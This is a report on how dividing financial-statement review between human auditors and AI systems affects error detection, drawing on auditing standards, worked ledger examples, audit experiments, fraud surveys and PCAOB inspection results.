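# Human Review and AI-Led Review of Financial Statements: How the Division of Labour Affects Error Detection

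## What a review of financial statements is and how its success is measured

A company's financial statements show what it owns, what it owes, and what it earned and spent over a period. Investors, lenders and tax authorities rely on them, so somebody normally checks them before the company issues them. People did this checking for most of the history of accounting, but AI systems now do part of it, and in some arrangements most of it. Whether this change leaves more or fewer errors undiscovered depends on how people and software divide the work, the kind of error, and how errors are counted.

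### From an invoice to a published figure

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes the main documents in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). The balance sheet lists assets, liabilities and shareholders' equity at a single date, and assets must equal liabilities plus equity. The income statement subtracts costs from revenue to give the profit or loss for a period. The cash flow statement tracks money in and out, and the net amount can differ a lot from profit. A further statement shows changes in shareholders' equity. The notes explain the accounting policies behind the figures and give detail on matters such as tax and pensions.

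A hypothetical company maintains lifts. On 1 October it invoices a customer $120,000 for the next twelve months of maintenance, due at once and non-refundable. The company's financial year ends on 31 December, and the customer pays in January. A clerk enters the invoice in the ledger, the company's running record of its transactions.

By the year end the company has done three months of the work, so $30,000 belongs in this year's revenue. It still owes the customer nine months of service, which is a $90,000 liability. The unpaid invoice is a $120,000 asset. Leaving costs and tax aside, equity rises by $30,000 and the balance sheet balances. In the cash flow statement, the $30,000 profit, minus the $120,000 the customer has not yet paid, plus the $90,000 liability, equals zero, which is right because no cash has come in. The company discloses in a note that it spreads maintenance revenue over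 the life of the contract.

Errors can enter at every step. The clerk can type $210,000 instead of $120,000, or lose the invoice. An accountant can book the full $120,000 as this year's revenue. A sales manager who is short of a target can invent the customer.

Checking the statements' arithmetic catches few errors of this kind. If the accountant books everything as revenue, the $90,000 liability disappears and equity rises by $120,000 instead of $30,000, but the balance sheet still balances and the cash flow still comes to zero. A reviewer has to read the contract to find the error.

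### Four kinds of check

The preparer's own review takes place inside the company. Finance staff compare the ledger with bank statements, a manager asks why maintenance revenue jumped in October, and the finance director approves the draft.

Working papers record what the staff of an accounting or audit firm tested and concluded. In an internal review, a more senior colleague reads them to check whether the work is sound. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), lists this kind of review among the things that make an auditor less likely to choose the wrong procedure, misapply the right one or misread the result.

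In a review engagement, an outside accountant gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions management and looks for inconsistent figures, and would not ordinarily read the lift contract. The accountant then reports whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement. Accountants also review the quarterly figures of American listed companies this way, under a separate standard (AS 4105).

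In a full audit, auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which IFAC defines as a high but not absolute level. They inspect contracts, write to the company's customers to confirm what they owe, and give an opinion on whether the statements as a whole are free from material misstatement. Outsiders tend to forget that auditors have no power of search and that the standard does not require them to be experts in spotting forged documents.

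From here on, "review" covers all four unless otherwise stated. Because they differ, a result from one, such as working-paper review, may not hold for another, such as a full audit.

### What counts as an error

The UK Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) defines a misstatement as a difference between what a financial statement reports and what the accounting rules require. The difference can be in an amount, classification, presentation or disclosure, so a missing note can be a misstatement even when every number is right. A misstatement can arise from error or fraud.

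For judging reviewers, a useful way to sort misstatements is by what it takes to find them:

- A mechanical error is a slip in recording or calculating, such as $210,000 typed for $120,000. Comparing the ledger with the invoice is enough to find it.
- A conceptual error misapplies an accounting rule. Booking the whole lift contract as this year's revenue is one. The ledger agrees with the invoice, and the reviewer needs to know the rule and the contract terms.
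- A fraudulent misstatement is deliberate, for example an invoice to a customer who does not exist, with a forged contract behind it. The documents agree with one another because somebody made them agree.

The standards make similar distinctions, though they don't use exactly these labels. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors should consider whether a misstatement reflects a difference in principle or in application, and whether it comes from fraud, misunderstood instructions or carelessness.

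Some misstatements are open to argument. The FRC separates factual misstatements, about which there is no doubt, from judgmental ones, where the auditor thinks that management's judgement was unreasonable or its accounting policy inappropriate. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), if the evidence supports a range of estimates and the company's figure lies outside it, the misstatement is the difference between that figure and the nearest reasonable estimate. Suppose an auditor thinks that future warranty claims will cost between $4 million and $5 million, and the company has recorded $3.5 million. The misstatement is $0.5 million. A second auditor whose range starts at $3.5 million would find no misstatement, so the number of errors in the statements depends partly on the auditor's judgement.

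### Materiality

Reviewers look only for material misstatements, which are those whose size or nature could influence the decisions of people who use the statements.

A common rule of thumb treats a misstatement of less than 5% of the relevant figure as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this rule as a first step but not as the final test. A small misstatement may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raises executives' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. Errors with opposite effects on profit also do not cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue, the statements are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

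Suppose the lift company books the whole contract as revenue and reports a profit of $2 million, and its bank can call in a loan if profit falls below $1.95 million. The $90,000 overstatement is 4.5% of reported profit, just under the rule of thumb. But the true profit is $1.91 million, so the error hides a breach of the loan terms.

This idea is hard to apply when planning an audit. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) requires auditors to set materiality as a specified amount, then set a lower amount, called tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts so that several smaller errors do not add up to a material one. According to the standard, it is ordinarily impractical to design procedures to detect misstatements that are material only because of their nature. Auditors must stay alert to such errors, but they plan their procedures mainly around amounts.

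### The audit risk model

Auditors often reason about missed errors with a simple product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before considering any controls; it is higher for a service contract that straddles the year end than for a cash sale. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines detection risk as the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists and could be material. The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but cannot change them. The auditor controls detection risk through the choice of procedures and the care taken in applying them.

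Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and believes that the company's controls would catch about half of material misstatements. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%. The PCAOB's sampling standard splits detection risk further. Auditors usually begin with analytical procedures, which compare the figures with expected values, and then test individual items. If the analytical procedures and other tests would miss 30% of the misstatements that the controls let through, the item tests can miss at most 33% of the rest, because 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) is about 0.33. With no useful controls and no other tests, the item tests can miss at most 5%, so the auditor needs a much larger sample.

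The detection risk in this calculation is a target that the auditor derives from a chosen level of audit risk. The calculation does not show whether the audit procedures met that target. IFAC describes assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement (the use of training, knowledge and experience within the standards) rather than precise measurement. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, but a forged contract that deceives the finance director may well deceive the auditor too.

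The PCAOB's version of the formula makes another large assumption, in a footnote: that non-sampling risk is negligible. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample gives a misleading picture of the whole. Non-sampling risk is everything else that can go wrong, including an auditor who has the right document in hand and does not notice the error in it. An auditor can check every single item and still miss a material misstatement. Asking customers to confirm the debts in the ledger, for instance, cannot be relied on to reveal debts that nobody recorded; to find unrecorded sales, the auditor might start from shipping documents. (An amended version of the paragraph on non-sampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

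This matters when comparing people with AI, because software that reads every invoice removes sampling risk but may still miss what is wrong with the invoices. The formula cannot be used to estimate whether it will.

### Three measures of success

The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a review finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the review wrongly marks as errors. Time to detection is how long an error stays in the books or the published statements before someone finds it.

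The detection rate and the false alarm rate mean little without each other, since a reviewer who marks everything finds every error. Suppose that 50 of a company's 10,000 invoices contain errors. A review marks 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. It also marks 199 of the 9,950 correct invoices, a false alarm rate of 2%. Even at these rates, only about one in six of the 239 marked invoices contains an error, and someone has to check them all to find out which.

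Auditing standards give far more weight to misses than to false alarms. IFAC excludes from audit risk the possibility that an auditor wrongly declares sound statements to be misstated, because that risk is ordinarily insignificant. The PCAOB treats a false alarm in sampling as a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily correct the mistake. That is sensible if someone has time for the further work, but less obviously so when software produces hundreds of false alarms.

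Detection rate and detection risk are closely related. Procedures with a 10% risk of missing a material misstatement should find about 90% of such misstatements. But studies often count errors of every size, and then one figure can't be calculated from the other.

Time to detection depends on the error as well as on the review. Someone will probably notice the mistyped $210,000 in January, when the customer pays $120,000. The conceptual error can go unnoticed until somebody reads the contract. Errors that nobody finds have no detection date, so the average time for errors found so far makes detection look faster than it is.

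### Why the true detection rate is unknown

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors were present, and nobody knows that for real financial statements. If a review finds 12 errors, the statements may have contained 12 or 40.

Auditors estimate errors they have not seen by projecting from a sample. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects $60,000 for the whole. But the projection is based only on errors the auditor recognised in the sample, so an error that the auditor examined and took for correct adds nothing to it.

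Researchers therefore use substitutes. The cleanest is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many a reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 13 of 20, the detection rate is 65%. This method is less realistic than an ordinary review because researchers can plant only the errors they think of, these errors may be more frequent than in ordinary books, and participants who know they are in a study may look harder.

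In a restatement, a company corrects and reissues financial statements that it published with an error. Restatements are real-world evidence that an error got past every earlier check, and they often show how long it went undetected. But they include only errors that someone eventually found and judged important enough to correct this way, so a fall in restatements could mean that statements have improved or that detection has worsened.

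Inspection findings come from regulators who re-examine a selection of audits. They usually concern the auditor's work. For example, an inspector may conclude that the auditor gathered too little evidence about revenue, even though the revenue figure was correct. Conversely, IFAC points out that the later discovery of a material misstatement does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards, because some misstatements will go undetected even in properly conducted audits.

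### Four ways to divide the work

This report uses "AI" in the broad sense that Stratopoulos and Wang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Accounting Research*, take from policy bodies such as the OECD. In this sense, AI means machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes both a statistical model that scores ledger entries by how unusual they are and a large language model that reads contracts. A flag is the mark such a system puts on an item to identify it as a possible error.

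The lift company's invoice could meet any of these arrangements:

- Human-only review: people check the statements without AI. An auditor picks the invoice for a sample, reads the contract and recalculates the revenue, perhaps in a spreadsheet.
- AI-assisted review: people do the checking and reach the conclusions, with AI output as one input. The auditor still reads the contract, with a language model's summary of its payment and service terms alongside.
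- AI-led review: AI does the checking, and people see mainly what it flags or summarises before they sign. Software compares all 10,000 invoices with their contracts and flags 239. Staff open those, and the engagement partner, the person in the audit firm who is responsible for the audit and its report, reads a summary.
- Fully automated review: AI checks the statements and nobody looks at the result before it is used. A small business's bookkeeping software checks the month's figures and sends them straight to a lender.

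The boundary between AI-assisted and AI-led review is blurred in practice, and firms may describe the same workflow either way. A practical test is to ask what happens to a wrong invoice that the AI does not flag. A person could still catch the error if they will examine the invoice anyway or might pick it for a sample. But if people open only flagged items, the review misses the error, which stays in the books until something outside the review reveals it.

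## How the division of work determines the share of errors found

When a person and an AI system both check a ledger, an error can come to light in two ways. The AI flags it and the reviewer agrees that it is wrong, or the AI passes over it and the reviewer finds it anyway. Adding the two gives the pair's detection rate:

D = a·c + (1 − a)·u

Here a is the share of errors that the AI flags, c is the share of these flags that the reviewer upholds, and u is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still finds. The formula holds for any review of this kind because the AI either flags an error or doesn't. Knowing c and u is hard because they describe a person working alongside a particular AI and can change when the AI does.

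### A worked example

In a hypothetical ledger of 10,000 entries, 100 are wrong. A person who checks every entry without AI finds 60 of the errors. An AI system flags 80 of the errors, and the reviewer upholds 90% of those flags, so together they find 72. The arrangements for dividing the work differ in what happens to the 20 errors the AI misses.

| Arrangement | a | c | u | Errors found, out of 100 |
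|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only review | 0 | – | 0.6 | 60 |
| AI-led review | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 72 |
| AI-assisted review, full attention | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 84 |
| AI-assisted review, relaxed attention | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 76 |
| AI-assisted review, weaker AI, relaxed attention | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 55 |

A reviewer with full attention checks the unflagged entries as carefully as they would without AI, while a reviewer with relaxed attention skims them, for reasons given in a later section.

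In the last row, the pair finds fewer errors than the person alone. The weaker AI contributes 45 and the reviewer adds only 10. To match the person alone, the reviewer would have to find 30% of the unflagged errors. If h is the person's detection rate without AI, the pair does better when u, the share of unflagged errors the reviewer finds, exceeds (h − a·c)/(1 − a). For the stronger AI this threshold is negative, so the pair does better even if the reviewer finds none of the unflagged errors.

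The formula also covers fully automated review. If the software corrects everything it flags, c is 1 and u is 0, so the stronger AI fixes 80 errors, more than AI-led review does. But it also changes every correct entry that it wrongly flagged.

D counts errors of every size, so a review that finds 84 of 100 can still leave a material misstatement.

### How much checking is worth the reviewer's time

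The table treats u as fixed, but reviewers choose how hard to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice for a worker who checks an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, the worker's chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before. Checking takes time now, and an error that gets through takes up more time later.

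The worker should stop checking when another minute would save less than a minute of expected damage. This happens when the chance that the draft still holds an undiscovered error falls to a threshold of κ divided by the difference between the time lost if an error escapes and the time needed to repair it now. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an escaped error wastes 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

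That threshold does not depend on how accurate the AI is. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and errors go undetected in 0.85% of drafts. If a better AI makes errors in only 2% of drafts, the best checking time falls to about 4 minutes, but errors still go undetected in 0.85%. That share falls only once the AI's error rate drops below the threshold, where checking is no longer worth the time.

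All this assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate. A worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value will check less and, if they still check at all, let through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested the effect of a false error rate, using AI reviewers instead of people to check short briefs that an AI had drafted from companies' SEC filings. A reviewer told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

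The exact numbers assume a simple search curve and at most one error that matters in each draft, and real ledgers are messier. But the model suggests why a rise in a may improve D less than the formula implies with u held fixed, because a reviewer who trusts the new system has good reason to look less and may cut back too far.

### False alarms and workload

If the AI flags 2% of the 9,900 correct entries in the invented ledger, it produces 198 false flags alongside the 80 true ones, so only about 29% of its flags mark actual errors.

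If each flag takes five minutes to check, 278 flags take about 23 hours, including 16 or 17 hours spent on false flags. Checking all 10,000 entries at the same pace would take 833 hours, and this time saving is the attraction of AI-led review. In assisted review with full attention, the reviewer still checks every entry, so the AI saves time only if its flags make the checking faster.

The share of flags that are correct falls as errors become rarer. If the ledger had 10 errors instead of 100, the same AI would raise 8 correct flags and about 198 false ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

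False alarms can also reduce c. A reviewer who has just dismissed thirty sound invoices may only glance at the thirty-first. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with practising auditors that varied how often a data tool's red flags were false. Auditors who faced more false positives were less sceptical towards the red flags. Consistently rewarding scepticism increased it, but not when the false positive rate was high. This evidence is more relevant than most on this point because it comes from statement audit, though the experiment measured scepticism rather than c.

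Making the AI more sensitive can therefore reduce the number of errors found. Suppose a lower flagging threshold lets the AI catch 95 of the 100 errors but also makes it flag 10% of the correct entries. The reviewer then has to check 1,085 flags, of which about 9% are real errors. If c drops from 0.9 to 0.7 as a result, AI-led review finds 66 or 67 errors instead of 72.

Rule-based tests of ledger entries, which auditors used long before machine learning, can also flag far more normal entries than anomalies. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) generated a synthetic year of bookkeeping for a garden-tool trader, with 51,076 entries, and planted 573 anomalies. They applied four standard tests: the largest postings, big cash payments, late postings, and postings at odd hours. The tests caught every anomaly because the researchers had planted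 them only among entries that the tests select. The tests also flagged 10,019 normal entries, so only about 5% of the flagged entries were anomalies.

The team then gave the test results to a machine-learning model as extra inputs. The model again caught all 573 anomalies, with 1,881 false flags, which raised the share of flagged entries that were real anomalies to 23%. Keeping only the entries that both the tests and a separate model had flagged cut the false flags further, to 1,214, but missed 19 anomalies. No auditor reviewed any of these lists, so the study counts the false flags that could lower c but does not measure c itself.

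A list of flagged entries may contain almost no false flags and still miss most types of error. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in real client ledgers and examined what an auditor would find by opening only the top-ranked entries. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies in the top 100. At least 95.8 of those were postings to an account that the company had never used before. An auditor who checked the top 100 would have had an almost perfect hit rate but learned almost nothing about the other four types. In the main set-up, anomalies made up 1.5% of postings, which would be about 4,200 on a ledger this size, so 98 hits would also be only about 2% of all the anomalies.

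Feeding reviewers' verdicts back into the detector did not solve this. On a public synthetic ledger with eight error types, feedback raised the hits per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of error types among those hits rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, so the detector mainly found more errors of the types it was already finding.

Auditors with too many flags to investigate can sometimes test only a sample. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards, and its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) allows sampling if the sample gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all the flagged items. In the invented ledger, opening 100 of the 278 flags at random would turn up about 29 real errors. The auditor could then estimate the errors among the remaining flags, but would not know which entries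 to correct. The guidance rules out tightening the software's settings just to reduce the number of flags. An auditor who lacks the time to investigate should change the audit plan instead.

### Samples and whole ledgers

The invented reviewer reads all 10,000 entries, but real auditors usually test a sample, which has a different purpose. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of the international sampling standard, describes a sample as a basis for a conclusion about the whole population.

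If an auditor draws 200 entries at random from the invented ledger, the sample contains two errors on average. An auditor who recognises 60% of the errors they look at has about a 70% chance of noticing at least one. Sampling is therefore a decent way to learn that something is wrong with the ledger, but a very poor way to find individual errors, because the auditor finds on average only about 1.2 of the 100.

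Auditors can improve on random sampling by concentrating on large entries, since a fifth of the items may hold 90% of an account's value. When the errors in a sample share a feature, the standard suggests that the auditor may also examine every item with that feature. For example, an auditor who finds two wrongly booked maintenance contracts might check all the maintenance contracts.

Software can test every entry, and the PCAOB accepts technology-assisted analysis of all items in a population as a way for American auditors to look for misstatements. This removes sampling risk, but the IAASB lists several gaps that remain. A tool that runs only on recorded transactions misses unrecorded sales. Somebody may have "cleansed" the data by removing odd-looking records before the test. The test may also not address the relevant risk, such as managers overriding the company's controls. For all such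 errors, a is zero, however many entries the software tests.

Sampling also changes what u can realistically be, because u is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer looks at multiplied by the share of those that they recognise. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example opens all 278 flags and then a random 500 of the 9,722 unflagged entries, at full attention. Then u is about 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, and the pair finds 72.6 errors on average instead of 72. This careful assisted review finds almost the same number of errors as AI-led review.

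The 500 entries are still useful as a check on the AI. They contain about one of its 20 misses on average, and the reviewer has a slightly less than even chance of noticing any, so finding none is weak evidence that the AI missed few errors. Lijo gives the usual rule that a reviewer needs about 3/r checks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below r. The AI's misses make up about 0.2% of the unflagged entries, so showing that the rate is no higher than that would take around 1,500 entries without an error, and a reviewer who recognises every error. Under the IAASB's guidance, auditors also need evidence about the unflagged items, though it can come from tests done elsewhere in the audit.

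### When both reviewers miss the same errors

The full-attention row in the table applies the person's 60% detection rate over all errors to the 20 that the AI missed. That is right only if those 20 are no harder for a person to find than the rest.

The 20 errors that the AI misses could be easier for the person to find. If the person is good at exactly what the AI is bad at, they find all 20 and the pair finds 92% of the errors. If all 20 are among the 40 that the person also misses, the pair finds 72%, the same as if nobody had looked for those 20. Each reviewer's own detection rate is the same in both cases.

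Measurements from other fields suggest that people and AI miss many of the same errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with groups of three people on 3,957 questions, on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans made by AI agents. Alone, the people were right on 62.5% of all the questions, but on only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, where zero would mean that they overlapped no more than chance predicts. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini was 0.60.

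The invented ledger can illustrate the effect of these correlations. At a correlation of 0.41, the person would miss about 16 of the 20 errors the AI misses, which makes u about 0.2 and D 76%. That is the same result as for relaxed attention, even though this reviewer is looking as hard as ever. If a second AI replaced the person, also found 60% of errors alone and had a correlation of 0.60 with the first, it would add almost nothing.

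Assistance seems to make the overlap larger. When people in the same study worked with suggestions from Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Gemini, their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% and 64.5%), because people did better where the AI was right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the drop.

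Radiology shows a similar overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

Some pairs of AI systems overlap much more than others in the errors they detect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested ten systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors that two systems detected, with a range from 0.2 to 0.54. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An unrecorded sale is a similar kind of error, so there is reason to doubt that more AI reviewers would find it. Combining the systems'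 findings also combines their false positives, which Litvak did not count.

A second reviewer may also help simply by being better than the first at finding errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by one model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model plus one by a second model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model, so the gain may have come from the second model's skill rather than its independence.

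### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) compares reviewing only AI flags with a design that adds ordinary human review. The study simulated checks on SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, so its results come from neither accounting nor an experiment. The simulation did not have a language model read case files or reviewers check flags.

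Under a 2025 law, states must pay part of their residents' benefits from October 2027 if their payment errors, over and under, reach 6% of the total paid. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before payment, but cannot recheck everything. Chohlas-Wood took government records of real cases in which auditors had already identified the errors, and simulated three ways to use the staff's time:

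- In AI-based review, staff check only the specific discrepancies that an AI has flagged.
- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their likelihood of error, and staff search the riskiest first without being pointed to a particular problem.
- In combined review, staff check the AI's flags first, in order of risk, and then search the cases that have no flags.

The results depend on assumed values. The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the case file, such as a mistyped wage, and none of those that leave no trace there, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Real errors account for 80% of its flags. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there. In the formula, a·c is therefore 0.8 × 0.8,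 or 64%, for a visible error and zero for an invisible one.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI-based review brought 19 below that threshold, risk-based review 25 and combined review 26. In California, AI flags alone were enough, and risk-based review took about ten times as much staff time. Massachusetts was still above 6% after AI-based review had caught every error the AI could detect. Where both risk-based and combined review got below the threshold, risk-based review took about seven times as much staff time at the median.

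Chohlas-Wood varied most of the assumptions. With a narrower set of visible errors, AI-based review reached the target in only 14 jurisdictions, while combined review still reached it in 25. When ordinary checks were assumed to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 2.8. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how well people find errors unaided.

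The study did not separately vary the share of flags that are real, and its figure of 80% looks optimistic next to the 23% in Gronewald and colleagues' garden-tool ledger. Doubling the time per flag, which costs about as much as doubling the number of flags, still left risk-based review 4.2 times as expensive. But that test leaves out any effect of false alarms on how carefully reviewers work. It also leaves out that staff in the combined design check a flagged case only for the flagged problem, so more false flags would mean fewer cases get an ordinary review.

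This restriction already mattered in the District of Columbia, the one jurisdiction that combined review failed to bring below 6%. It needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, but combined review eliminated 55%. When Chohlas-Wood let staff also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though most had to spend more on reviews.

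## What human reviewers find and miss without AI

The reviewer in the invented ledger found 60% of the errors without AI. People who review audit working papers in experiments usually do worse. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) sums up this research as showing that reviewers rarely find more than half of the seeded errors, even in highly simplified tasks. Audit firms, however, don't rely on a single reviewer.

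### The layers of an audit team

When an audit team tests the lift company's maintenance revenue, the work typically passes through several people:

1. The preparer, often a junior auditor, picks a sample of invoices, reads the contracts, recalculates the revenue and records all this in a working paper.
2. A senior checks the paper in detail, for example whether its figures agree with the ledger and whether the preparer tested every item in the sample. The preparer answers the senior's questions or redoes the work.
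3. A manager considers whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the company is right to spread this revenue over twelve months at all.
4. The engagement partner concentrates on the riskiest areas and the hardest judgements.
5. For listed companies, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team evaluates its main judgements before the firm issues the report.

Audit managers spend more than half of their time reviewing working papers, according to Bamber and Ramsay in *Workpaper Reviews*.

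Everyone above the preparer works mostly from the preparer's working papers rather than the contracts. If the preparer overlooks a cancellation clause and records only the price and dates, the manager has little chance of noticing.

### Which layer finds which errors

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Ramsay (1994), which found that seniors were better than managers at detecting mechanical errors and worse at detecting conceptual ones. Gold and colleagues explain that conceptual errors in working papers are misapplied audit procedures or misread test results. Staff auditors, who rank below seniors, are likewise better than seniors at detecting mechanical errors and worse at detecting conceptual ones.

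Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, studied auditors who specialise in an industry. The study treated a senior and a manager as a team by combining the errors each had found while working alone. The seniors' work increased the number of mechanical errors the team detected, and the managers' work increased the number of conceptual ones. This is good evidence that the two ranks complement each other, but in a real audit the manager knows that a senior has already reviewed the file.

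Specialists can find many more errors than the usual 50%. Gold and colleagues report that specialists in this experiment found 75% of the errors that are common in their industry, but they also cite the experiment as evidence that detection falls below 50% in more realistic settings. The two figures may refer to different reviewers or errors, so 75% is better read as what specialists can achieve on familiar errors than as a typical rate.

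Seniors and managers seem to work best when both look for every kind of error, even if they have different strengths and the overlap looks wasteful. Professional guidance once recommended that each rank look only for the errors it is good at finding. Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested this with 35 managers and 39 seniors in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*. The specialised reviews took longer and were less accurate than reviews in which people looked for everything.

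Reviewers may also need experience of doing the work they check. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016), some accounting students prepared audit tests before reviewing working papers, while others only reviewed. Those who had prepared tests found more of the mechanical seeded errors. The presence of a high-ranking auditor also raised detection, especially among students who had prepared tests first. The participants were students rather than auditors, but the result matters because firms increasingly send basic audit tasks to service centres, so the people who will later review this work get no practice at doing it.

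None of these experiments measures how many misstatements an audit finds in a client's accounts. Some errors in working papers have no effect on the financial statements. And if a preparer accepts a forged contract, the working paper may contain no error that a reviewer could find.

### How real misstatements and frauds come to light

Another way to study detection is to collect the misstatements that auditors recorded in their working papers. These studies have found that most detected misstatements fall in a small number of accounts, and that problems with the client's personnel are a major cause. Simple procedures, such as asking questions and comparing figures with expectations, are effective at finding misstatements. But as *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* explains, these studies draw mainly on errors that auditors detected. They can show which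 procedures found errors, but not what share of errors the auditors missed.

The largest collection of fraud cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of these tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13%, and external audit only 2%.

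That 2% is the share of cases in the survey that auditors found first, not a detection rate, though it is sometimes taken as a measure of how bad auditors are at finding fraud. An auditor gets no credit for a fraud that an employee reported a month before the audit would have found it. Theft or misuse of the organisation's assets also featured in 90% of the cases, often in amounts that an auditor would consider immaterial, while financial statement fraud featured in only 6%. Still, auditors looking for fraud would benefit from finding out what staff have been complaining about.

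The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Financial statement fraud lasted a median of 24 months, long enough to get through at least one annual audit if the organisation had one. It also caused the largest median loss, $1 million, compared with $104,000 for all cases. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

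Frauds detected through account reconciliation, in which staff compare two sets of records, had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 18 months for those detected by external audit. ACFE concludes that active checking can uncover fraud faster. That is plausible, but reconciliation may catch frauds that are easier to find, and staff can do it every month, while an audit usually happens once a year. These durations also exclude undiscovered frauds.

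### What inspectors find in finished audits

Inspections offer more recent evidence on statement audits. The most serious category in the PCAOB's American inspections, called Part I.A, covers audits in which the firm had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in this category at the six largest firms:

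| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across every firm that it inspected, large and small, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

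A deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the auditor missed an error. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the statements were wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures. A deficiency can also concern the audit of internal controls, on which American auditors of many listed companies give a separate opinion.

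Very few deficiencies lead to a restatement. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the American audit profession, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025 resulted in one. Because inspectors can see only so much, the number of misstated accounts among those audits could be higher.

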